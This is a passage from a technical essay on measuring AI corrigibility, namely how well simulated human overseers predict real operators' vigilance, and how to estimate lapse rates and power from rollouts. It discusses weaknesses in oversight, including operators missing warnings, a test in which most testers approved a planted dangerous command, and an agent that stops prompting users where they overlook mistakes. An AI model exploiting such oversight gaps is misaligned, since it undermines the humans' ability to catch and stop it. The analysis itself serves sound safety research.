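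### Learning a convenient model

The "wishful thinking" that Heitzig and Potham warn about could arise if training rewards high scores as well as accurate predictions. In the menu example, the robot can give up to 2.4 bits of power to a person with β = 3, but only 1.1 bits to a person with β = 2. Observing a real person with β = 2 would move the model's estimate of β towards 2, but if training also adjusted the model to increase the robot's score, it would push the estimate upwards. The gridworld experiment avoided this by fixing the simulated human's behaviour before the robot learned its own.

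Even the correct β can allow more than one prediction of how a person will act. Heitzig and Potham describe a modelled person for whom the value of acting well now depends on how well they expect to act later. For some values of β, the equations have three solutions. In the pessimistic one, the person sees little point in the better action and often doesn't take it, which confirms their low expectations. In the optimistic one, they act well because they expect to keep doing so. A training process that favours high scores would tend to settle on the optimistic solution, whether or not it described the real person.

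Some predictions also change the behaviour they predict. An agent that expects its operator to miss alarms might start handling the alarms itself. With nothing left to do, the operator stops watching, and the prediction comes true. The human model would then look accurate in the records, although the operator might have stayed alert if the agent had expected that. Heitzig and Potham accept that models used for decisions can't always avoid such predictions, but suggest that querying the model about counterfactuals might help.

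### What theorems about reward inference add

Researchers have studied errors in the human model in more detail in a related problem, reward inference, in which a program infers what a person wants from their behavior. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much such errors can distort the inferred reward.

When people choose from a continuous range of actions, Hong and colleagues show that in the worst case a model can match a person arbitrarily closely and still lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose someone choosing numbers between 0 and 1 prefers low ones, except for a strong attraction to a tiny range around 0.9. Because the range is so narrow, the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the program has seen only one choice and it fell in that range, the program infers a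 preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded choices.

They also prove a reassuring result for people whose choices change smoothly with what they want. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Under a precise version of this condition,

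expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average model error.

Model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and predicted choices, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this error halves the bound. The constant c is larger when people's choices depend more sharply on the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made the human model more like the players, the inferred reward became more accurate, with no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the reward. This is encouraging, but the test used a program trained to imitate the ten players in place of a real human, so it left out any habits the program failed to learn.

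Later results are less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays below a given level, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the human model can cause very large errors in that reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents such conditions as a way to determine how accurate a human model must be for the inferred reward to be reliable.

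The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), people's irrationality sometimes helped and sometimes hindered the program, but wrongly assuming they were Boltzmann-rational did much more damage. A short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and the program then concludes they don't want the larger one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worse case, in which a robot is wrong about which options the person had and infers the opposite of what they want.

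Small mistakes about β seem easier to tolerate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the goal, or whose behaviour is more random or less random than the program assumes. The inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result doesn't cover demonstrators who never behave randomly.

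All these theorems apply directly to shutdown instructability if designers infer the human's utility function from behaviour. Vigilance and caution depend on that function, so an error in it can change which situations seem to warrant a shutdown.

The power measure uses the human model to predict what a person with a given goal would do, not to infer the person's goals. For any one plan, a small error in that prediction has a small effect on the plan's value. In the plant example, an error of 0.01 in v changes a plan's value by 0.1. The discouraging theorem has no counterpart here, because a narrow spike in someone's behaviour can't change an average by much.

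The reassuring theorem doesn't protect the agent's choice of plan from errors in the human model either, because it averages those errors only over the situations the person encounters, given their actual goal. Suppose the plant's operator has only worked under plan A. When the work is going badly under that plan, the divergence between their real and predicted requests is about 0.002, so the human model looks excellent. Under plan B the divergence is 0.56, nearly 300 times as large. Hong and colleagues also define a worst-case divergence, which covers every situation and every goal. A limit on this divergence would restrict how badly the agent could choose, but nobody can calculate it from records of plan A.

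## Estimating the terms from simulated runs

Even if designers knew exactly how the chemical plant's operator behaves, they would still have to estimate from simulated runs how often the operator misses a necessary shutdown. Some terms in these measures take far more runs to estimate than others.

To estimate vigilance under one policy, a program draws a situation at random, runs the agent up to the moment of the request and uses the human model to generate the person's response. If the person should have requested shutdown and didn't, the program records a lapse. The estimated vigilance probability is the share of runs without a lapse. To estimate power, the program gives the modelled person one possible goal at a time and counts how often they attain it.

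If the true proportion is p and the n rollouts are independent, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a lapse rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5 percentage points with 400 rollouts and 0.1 with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

### When no run contains a lapse

Shutdown instructability allows no lapses, and no finite number of simulated runs can show that the lapse rate is zero. If a simulation records no lapses, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The highest lapse rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record is a better guide. If the lapse rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n clean runs show with 95% confidence that the lapse rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean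 runs, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to safety tests of language models. Kaur also shows that a clean record is weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing 520 tests without a failure, and halving its failure rate raises that chance only to 77%.

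Short tests can therefore pass unsafe systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a 100-episode exam that a robot skill fails if it triggers a single safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% per episode completes all 100 episodes without an abort 37% of the time. If developers submitted five such skills, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one did so.

Designers can sometimes learn more from each run by starting every rollout with a fault. In the plant, the work goes badly only 10% of the time, so 90% of ordinary rollouts can't contain a lapse. If every rollout starts with a fault, designers can show that the overall lapse rate is below 1 in 10,000 by showing that the operator misses fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 runs without a miss. But they have to know how common faults are. If faults actually occur 20% of the time, the limit on the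 lapse rate doubles to 2 in 10,000.

The bound also assumes the runs are independent. Suppose 30,000 rollouts come from 300 starting situations, with 100 rollouts each, and the situation alone determines whether the operator lapses. The designers then have only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors for clustered data like this. Researchers often ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

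Dependence between the steps of a process matters even more if designers test the steps separately and multiply the resulting probabilities. Suppose an agent escapes control only if two operators miss the same warning, and each misses 1% of warnings. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss a given warning. But if the misses all come from a power cut that blanks both screens, the actual chance is 1 in 100.

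*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for dangerous multi-step tasks, uses an example with this structure. It shows that limiting the average success rate at each step isn't enough to limit the risk of the whole task. The paper's guarantee requires the limit to hold after every possible history.

The same record of failed tests can support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of a task's four stages. If every failure sends it back to the start, this record limits its chance of completing the task to 1% over as many as 169 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps its progress, the same limit covers only ten attempts.

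### Comparing two policies

An optimiser needs to know which of two policies is better, which can take more rollouts than estimating either one. Suppose the true lapse rates are 1.0% and 1.2%. With n independent rollouts of each policy, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988)/n).

The gap of 0.2 percentage points equals two standard errors when n is about 22,000, or 44,000 rollouts in total. Even then, the estimated gap falls short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching that threshold to 80% takes roughly twice as many rollouts.

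Much of this noise comes from chance differences between runs, such as one policy facing more faults or a more distracted operator. Designers can remove some of it by using the same random draws for both policies, a technique called common random numbers. Each pair of rollouts then has the same fault at the same minute and the same moments of inattention, so most pairs end the same way.

Suppose that only the worse policy lapses in 0.25% of pairs and only the better one lapses in 0.05%. The outcomes then differ in 0.3% of pairs, and about 3,000 pairs are enough to make the gap equal two standard errors. That is 6,000 rollouts instead of 44,000. The saving follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

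Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Shared draws help if they make the covariance positive, meaning that whatever causes a lapse under one policy tends to cause one under the other. If a loud noise distracts the operator under one policy but wakes them up under the other, sharing the draws makes the comparison noisier. *Cord* (2026), a paper on text generation, proves that sharing can't do harm in the special case where the two settings being compared are independent draws from the same distribution.

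The program also has to match the draws to events. If it takes the next random number from a list, one extra event in one run shifts every later draw, and the two runs no longer use the same random numbers for the same events. Giving each operator a separate number for each minute avoids this.

### The Gumbel-max coupling

Sharing randomness between two policies is simple when a person has only two possible responses. The program draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both policies, and the person lapses under a policy if the number is below their lapse probability for that policy. With three or more responses, the randomness can be shared in many ways. A coupling is a rule for pairing the responses under the two policies.

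Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose the Gumbel-max coupling. For each response j, the program draws a number u_j between 0 and 1 and converts it into g_j = −log(−log u_j). The person then gives the response with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j,

where p_j is the probability of response j. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. To compare two policies, the program keeps the same g_j and changes only the p_j.

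The method suits a Boltzmann-rational human particularly well, because log p_j is then β times the value of the response, plus a constant. The numbers g_j act as random noise in how attractive each response seems.

For example, suppose a person makes the right request with probability 0.73 under one policy and 0.88 under another. With separate draws, the two simulated requests differ in 32% of pairs. With the Gumbel-max coupling, they differ in only 15%, because a simulated person who makes the right request under the first policy always makes it under the second. The coupling therefore takes 58% fewer rollouts to measure the difference between the two probabilities to a given precision.

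The same technique works if a language model plays the overseer or the agent. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to a list of probabilities. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) run different models with the same random draws. A standard sampler already uses the Gumbel-max method, so the researchers only have to give both models the same random seed.

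One experiment compared two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Shared draws cut the number of samples needed for a given precision by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. Shared draws would therefore probably help designers most when they compare slight variations of one policy, where differences are hardest to detect.

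### Why data cannot settle the coupling

The choice of coupling doesn't affect either policy's average lapse rate or the difference between the averages, so a poor choice only wastes rollouts when estimating them. But the coupling can determine the answer to questions about what the same person would have done in the same case.

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four possible outcomes, which we can treat as an operator's responses to a warning.

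| Response | Probability under the old policy | Probability under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.25 | 0 |
| Log it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Call a colleague | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Request shutdown | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An operator logged a warning under the old policy. To work out what they would have done under the new one, a program could divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per response, in the order of the table, and use one random number for both policies. Since the operator logged the warning under the old policy, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new policy, that range belongs to "call a colleague", so the operator would certainly have called a colleague. If the program instead puts "request shutdown" before "call a colleague", the operator would certainly have requested shutdown. With the Gumbel-max coupling, they would have logged the warning again with probability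 0.77 and requested shutdown with probability 0.23.

All three methods reproduce every probability in the table. No experiment can distinguish between them, because an operator faces each warning under only one policy. Showing the operator the same warning again under the new policy doesn't help, since they might be in a different mood or remember the first time.

Oberst and Sontag defend their coupling with a condition called counterfactual stability, which says that a person's response can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original response. This rules out a change from logging the warning to calling a colleague, because calling a colleague became less likely while logging the warning stayed equally likely. The condition is plausible but is still an assumption about people.

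*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) shows how much can depend on the choice of coupling. In one example, the alternative situation has two possible outcomes, with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max coupling changes these to 0.35 and 0.65 once what actually happened is taken into account. Without any assumption about the coupling, each could be anything from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues object to the Gumbel-max result because the second outcome could have happened in the real case and didn't, so it shouldn't become more likely in the imagined one. Adding that requirement to counterfactual stability gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

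Carey and Everitt's equivalence theorem requires a change of values to preserve vigilance case by case. If we know only that an operator is vigilant in 90% of simulated cases both before and after a change, the change could have removed vigilance in anywhere from none to 10% of cases, depending on the coupling. The theorem's condition holds only if the change removed vigilance in none of them.

Even a ranking can depend on the coupling if designers rank policies by how often one beats another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three language models and two questions, where one model has the highest average win rate with separate draws and another has the highest with shared draws. More samples would not make the two rankings agree, but comparing average scores avoids the problem.

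### An average inside a yes-or-no test

So far, we have assumed that the program is told which situations call for a shutdown. In practice, it has to estimate this too. To estimate whether continuing from a situation is worse on average than stopping, the program has to simulate many further runs from that situation and average the results, so each outer run needs its own set of inner runs.

Suppose continuing is really better than stopping by 0.1, and the result of a single inner run has a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 inner runs then has a standard error of 0.1. About 16% of the time, this average has the wrong sign and the program misjudges the case.

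If every situation is like this and the operator never requests shutdown, the operator is perfectly vigilant, but the program reports a lapse rate of 16%. Checking more situations only narrows the margin of error around that figure. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect, in which an estimate with a fixed number of inner runs generally settles on a wrong answer however many outer runs there are.

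More inner runs reduce the false lapse rate. In this example, 400 runs bring it down to 2.3%, and about 1,400 bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Checking 30,000 situations with 1,400 inner runs each would take 42 million rollouts, and false lapses would still be as common as the real ones the designers were trying to rule out.

Researchers in finance face the same problem when they estimate the chance that a portfolio's expected loss exceeds some limit. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how much computing several methods need. Under suitable conditions, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of inner runs. The table shows how much more computing each method needs to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.001.

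| Method | Increase in computing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, with no inner runs | 100 times |
| Same number of inner runs everywhere | 1,000 times |
| More inner runs for close calls | about 320 times |
| Multilevel method with more inner runs for close calls | about 225 times |

The multilevel method makes a rough estimate from many situations with few inner runs each, then corrects it using fewer situations with more inner runs. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) describes how to find the close calls by adding inner runs to each situation until the estimated margin is large enough compared with its spread. Xu and Wang get the same rate as in the last row by first averaging over one of the outer random variables, which smooths out the jump between yes and no.

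Sometimes designers can avoid nesting. If the operator's screen can show only five messages, the program can estimate the value of continuing for each message and reuse that estimate. Rainforth and colleagues prove that errors in cases like this shrink at the ordinary rate if small changes in the inner average cause only small changes in the result. A yes-or-no test doesn't meet that condition, but it causes problems only when the margin for one of the messages is close to zero.

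Designers could also measure the loss from lapses instead of counting them. Misjudging a close call adds little to the loss, because the two options are worth nearly the same. In the example with 100 inner runs, the program would report an average loss of about 0.008 when the true loss is zero, which is much less misleading than a lapse rate of 16%. This would fit the weaker guarantee, which limits the average loss, but it wouldn't show that vigilance holds with probability one.

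Simulating people who reason about one another can add further layers of inner runs. For example, an operator might decide whether to intervene by imagining what the agent will do, and the agent might be imagining the operator. With two layers of inner runs, Rainforth and colleagues' best general rate implies that ten times the precision takes 10,000 times as many runs.

### Squaring a noisy estimate

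Heitzig and Potham's power measure adds up the squares of a person's chances of attaining each goal. Squaring also creates a bias. If a person attains a goal with probability V and the program estimates this from n rollouts, the expected square of the estimate is

V² + V(1 − V)/n.

Suppose a person attains each of many goals 10% of the time and the program estimates each success rate from ten rollouts. The square of the true rate is 0.010, but the expected square of the estimate is 0.010 + 0.009 = 0.019. This inflates measured power by log₂ 1.9, or about 0.9 bits. With 100 rollouts per goal, the inflation falls to about 0.12 bits.

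The bias is much smaller for reliable goals. At V = 0.9, ten rollouts inflate the estimate of power by only 0.02 bits. Because the bias depends on how reliable the goals are, an optimiser could favour the wrong situation, as in this comparison.

| Situation | True X | Expected estimate of X from ten rollouts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 goals, each attainable 10% of the time | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 2 goals, each attainable 90% of the time | 1.62 | 1.64 |

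The person has more power with the two reliable goals, but the estimate is higher for the hundred unreliable ones. Sampling error can therefore cancel the exponent's intended preference for reliable options.

Rainforth and colleagues describe a simple remedy, in which the program estimates V twice from separate sets of rollouts and multiplies the two estimates. Because their errors are independent, the product is correct on average. This removes the bias from X, but not from quantities calculated from X, such as 1/X, which the robot uses to combine people. Noise in X makes 1/X too high on average, by about 4% if the estimate of X has a standard error of 20%. It makes the logarithm of X too low on average, but by less.

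Published experiments show little about how large these errors are in practice. Carey and Everitt work out their examples exactly, so sampling error doesn't arise. The main text of Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives no variance for the estimated power across its five training runs.

A rough calculation suggests that noise need not be a problem in a world as small as the gridworld. If a person can reach each of 50 cells half the time, 100 rollouts per cell give a standard error of about 0.04 bits and a bias of about 0.01 bits. Both are small compared with the one bit gained by opening the door. In a larger world with thousands of unlikely goals, the same number of rollouts per goal could badly inflate the result.

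### Reusing recorded runs

Designers may have thousands of runs from an old policy and want to evaluate a new one without running it. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one. At each step, the program divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability of taking it. The weight of the run is the product of these ratios.

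If the records come from real operators, this method doesn't need a human model. But the weights become extremely uneven in long runs. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The average squared weight is

(0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²)ᵀ = 1.04ᵀ

after T steps. Dividing the number of recorded runs by this figure shows roughly how many direct runs of the new policy they are worth.

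| Steps per run | Value of 10,000 recorded runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 6,800 direct runs |
| 50 | about 1,400 |
| 100 | about 200 |
| 200 | about 4 |

At 100 steps, a run that contains each action 50 times has a weight of 0.13, while a few unusual runs have weights in the hundreds or more and dominate the average. Collecting more records improves the estimate only slowly, because the number required grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the old policy never took an action that the new one relies on, such as sending the operator a report every minute, the records can't provide an estimate.

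Oberst and Sontag used a simulated hospital to show that reweighting records can give misleading estimates. They learned a new treatment policy for sepsis from 1,000 patient records and evaluated it by importance sampling. By this estimate, the new policy was better than the old one, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator. Sampling error was one problem, and another was that the records left out patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. A simulation based on the same records also overestimated how well the new policy would do.

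The researchers then used the Gumbel-max coupling to generate alternative histories for individual patients. In some of these histories, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. So a coupling can help experts find suspicious cases even if nobody can verify the histories.

### Choosing the luckiest policy

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 policies, using 400 rollouts of each, and every policy has a true lapse rate of 5%. The average policy has 20 lapses in its 400 rollouts, but the policy with the fewest typically has about eight. The optimiser picks that policy, whose estimated lapse rate is about 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval around that estimate runs from about 0.6% to 3.4%, so it excludes the true rate.

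Designers can detect luck by running the chosen policy again with fresh random draws. If the first result was luck, the estimate will probably return to about 5%. This check doesn't detect a plan that scores too high because of an error in the human model, since that plan would score just as well the second time.

Using more rollouts in the search also helps. With 40,000 per policy, the luckiest of the 1,000 policies would appear to have a lapse rate of about 4.6%. Common random numbers can help too, because chance affects policies equally if they respond to the same draws in the same way. But an optimiser that keeps reusing one fixed set of draws may find a policy that does well on those draws and badly on others, so the final test still needs fresh draws.

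### What more rollouts cannot fix

More rollouts can't reduce model error. In the plant, a million simulated faults would give the model's prediction for the untried reports to within about 0.01 percentage points, but that prediction is nearly 20 points too high.

The same limit applies if designers fit the human model to data. Suppose an operator caught 196 of 200 real faults, which gives an estimated rate of 98% with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Simulating a million faults at that rate reduces the simulation's standard error to 0.014 points, but the designers still know the real operator's rate only to within about a point.

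Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, account for this uncertainty by replacing each estimated probability with the range that the data allow. They then calculate how much the answer to a counterfactual question could vary across all models within those ranges and all couplings that satisfy their two assumptions. More real data, unlike more simulation, can narrow the ranges.

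Rollouts also can't show that the simulated situations match the ones the agent will meet. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in real use, and they note that their tests don't check this assumption.

Designers can therefore stop simulating fairly early if they suspect a sizeable model error. For a lapse rate of 5%, about 1,900 rollouts give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the human model is wrong by 2 points, the typical total error is about 2.06 points. A hundred times as many rollouts would reduce it only to about 2.00, so designers would learn more by observing real operators.

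## What happens when the modelled human is replaced by a real one

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a corrigibility measure's predictions about overseers with what real overseers do. Experiments on corrigibility mostly test the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, proposes a way to change an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, and tests the method in two gridworlds and on language models that write code. In *ShutdownMod*, the tester inserts the shutdown request, so no overseer has to notice that one is needed.

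The evidence on human models is therefore indirect. Some researchers have trained agents with simulated partners and then paired the agents with people. Others have compared people with language models that imitate them, or watched people supervise AI agents. Only a few of these studies measure anything close to vigilance.

### Agents that trained with a simulated partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players fill pots with onions and deliver soup for a shared score. The experiment compared agents trained only with other AI agents to one trained with an imitation of a human player.

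They expected human models to matter more in cooperative games than in competitive ones, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their cooperative example, an agent expects its partner to make the best move, which would earn the pair 8 points. The partner makes the other move and the pair gets 1, the worst result available. An agent that relies on its overseer to stop it can fail in the same way if the overseer doesn't act as expected.

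Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games on each of five kitchen layouts. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as an agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a real person during testing. With this stand-in, the agent trained with a human model did far better than the agents trained only with other AI agents.

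The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model came first on three layouts and roughly matched the best alternative on the other two. The ranking therefore held with real people, but the advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, some agents kept to one route even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The imitation model never learned this, so the simulation underestimated how well people would cope with such agents.

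An agent that planned its moves with a human model was more fragile. It did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but it could get stuck in a loop when it planned with one of two imitation models and played with the other, even though both imitated players from the same pool.

Later Overcooked studies found other gaps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. An agent whose training partners all wanted the highest score adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. A power measure could fail in the same way if its designers leave a goal out of its set. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to simulate. Only one agent helped people score more than they averaged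 with an expert human partner.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of human models. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the design, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine of which had an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight human models with the recordings. Four of the models show the main differences. The table converts the paper's accuracy scores into typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming that the scores use natural logarithms.

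| Human model | Typical probability given to the person's real action | Share of the house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Planner that maximises reward | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model built houses almost perfectly but predicted people's actions very poorly. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and the model gave the ones people took a probability of 0.0005%, a tenth of what guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would have given.

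The pure imitation model was the best at predicting single actions, but it built only about half as much as real people did in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate over a session. Any estimate from rollouts could have the same problem, since a human model can predict the next action well and still produce unrealistic runs. Combining imitation with planning made whole sessions much more realistic with little loss of accuracy. The combined model predicted people slightly less well when they had an assistant, with the typical probability it assigned to their actions falling from 14% to 11%.

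Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with imitation plus planning did best. The researchers chose one of the imitation-plus-planning assistants for a study with real people.

In simulation, this assistant reduced the number of actions the person needed from 245 to 179 (27%). An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved about 2%. Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The simulated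 ranking of the assistants again held with real people. However, with 16 people it is easier to show that there was a saving than to show that it matched the simulated 27%.

The participants also corrected the assistant. If it built walls too high and someone broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. This is encouraging, but the participants could see the correct design throughout, so mistakes were easy to spot. They also never had to decide whether the assistant should stop altogether.

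*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies a situation closer to oversight. The researchers trained a model to predict when a user would intervene in a web-browsing agent's work, and the agent asked for input only when an intervention seemed likely. In preliminary results, users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than one they had tried earlier, though practice may explain some of the increase.

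A model like this predicts when people will intervene, which can differ from when they should. If a user always overlooks a certain kind of mistake, the model will predict no intervention there. The agent will then stop asking about the actions for which the user most needs a prompt, and the user may be happier with the agent as a result.

### Language models in the user's place

Developers often test AI agents with a language model that plays the user. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the simulated user might try to change a flight or return a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 of these tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same agent.

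The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would underestimate the agent's failure rate by about 39%. The agent's success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models built specially to imitate people, probably because those four had trouble following the instructions for their roles.

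Simulated users gave more information at the start than real people did, and were more polite and less varied. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shows this pattern.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People complained when things went wrong, whereas simulated users tended to politely suggest trying something else. This matters for oversight because an overseer who works around an agent's mistakes is less likely to stop it. But Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases across all messages, including those that didn't follow a mistake. These counts don't show how a person or a simulator responds to a particular failure, and vigilance depends on that response.

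Stronger models won't necessarily fix this, because outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic at simulating users. Telling GPT-5-mini how real people behave made some of its habits more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. If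 designers used such a simulator to check vigilance, its errors could be larger for some groups of overseers than for others, and an average over all overseers would hide the difference.

Shutdown instructability concerns one agent and one human, so ideally the human model would represent that person. Researchers have tried to build such models, called digital twins, by giving a language model detailed information about an individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented, which means that one set of answers accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information.

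An earlier study, which used two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people, had better results. Its twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again later. The data are not public, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Both studies measured answers to questions, and someone who says they would stop an agent may still fail to notice that it needs stopping.

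Studies of programming come closer to the supervision of agents. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into tests, with a language model in the developer's place. With most agents, the simulated developer made 72% to 74% of the requests the real one had made, and 66% to 72% of the simulated developer's requests matched something in the recording. Both figures were slightly lower when the agent was GPT-5.5, and the researchers suggest that a more capable agent leaves less for the user to ask for.

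That explanation is plausible, but the recording can't confirm it, because it contains only the developer's responses to the original agent.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) partly tests how simulated users respond to a different agent. It assumes that a developer who objected to something the agent did would not have needed to object if the agent had avoided it. Each session is replayed with one agent that repeats the unwelcome actions and another that avoids them. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids them should succeed more often for the effort it demands of the user. This checks whether the simulated user's behaviour changes in the right direction, but it relies on an assumption about what that direction is. The test also starts from mistakes that developers noticed, so it can't show whether a simulated user overlooks the same mistakes as a real one.

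### Overseers and planted errors

The most direct way to measure an overseer's vigilance is to plant an error that should make them intervene and see whether they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends doing this routinely and giving overseers who miss the errors a break, a different task or retraining.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of real overseers. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

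The sampling error is only about one percentage point, but other features of the test make the figure hard to generalise. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. The fall over time may partly reflect differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, these biases would have to be enormous to hide a vigilance probability close to one.

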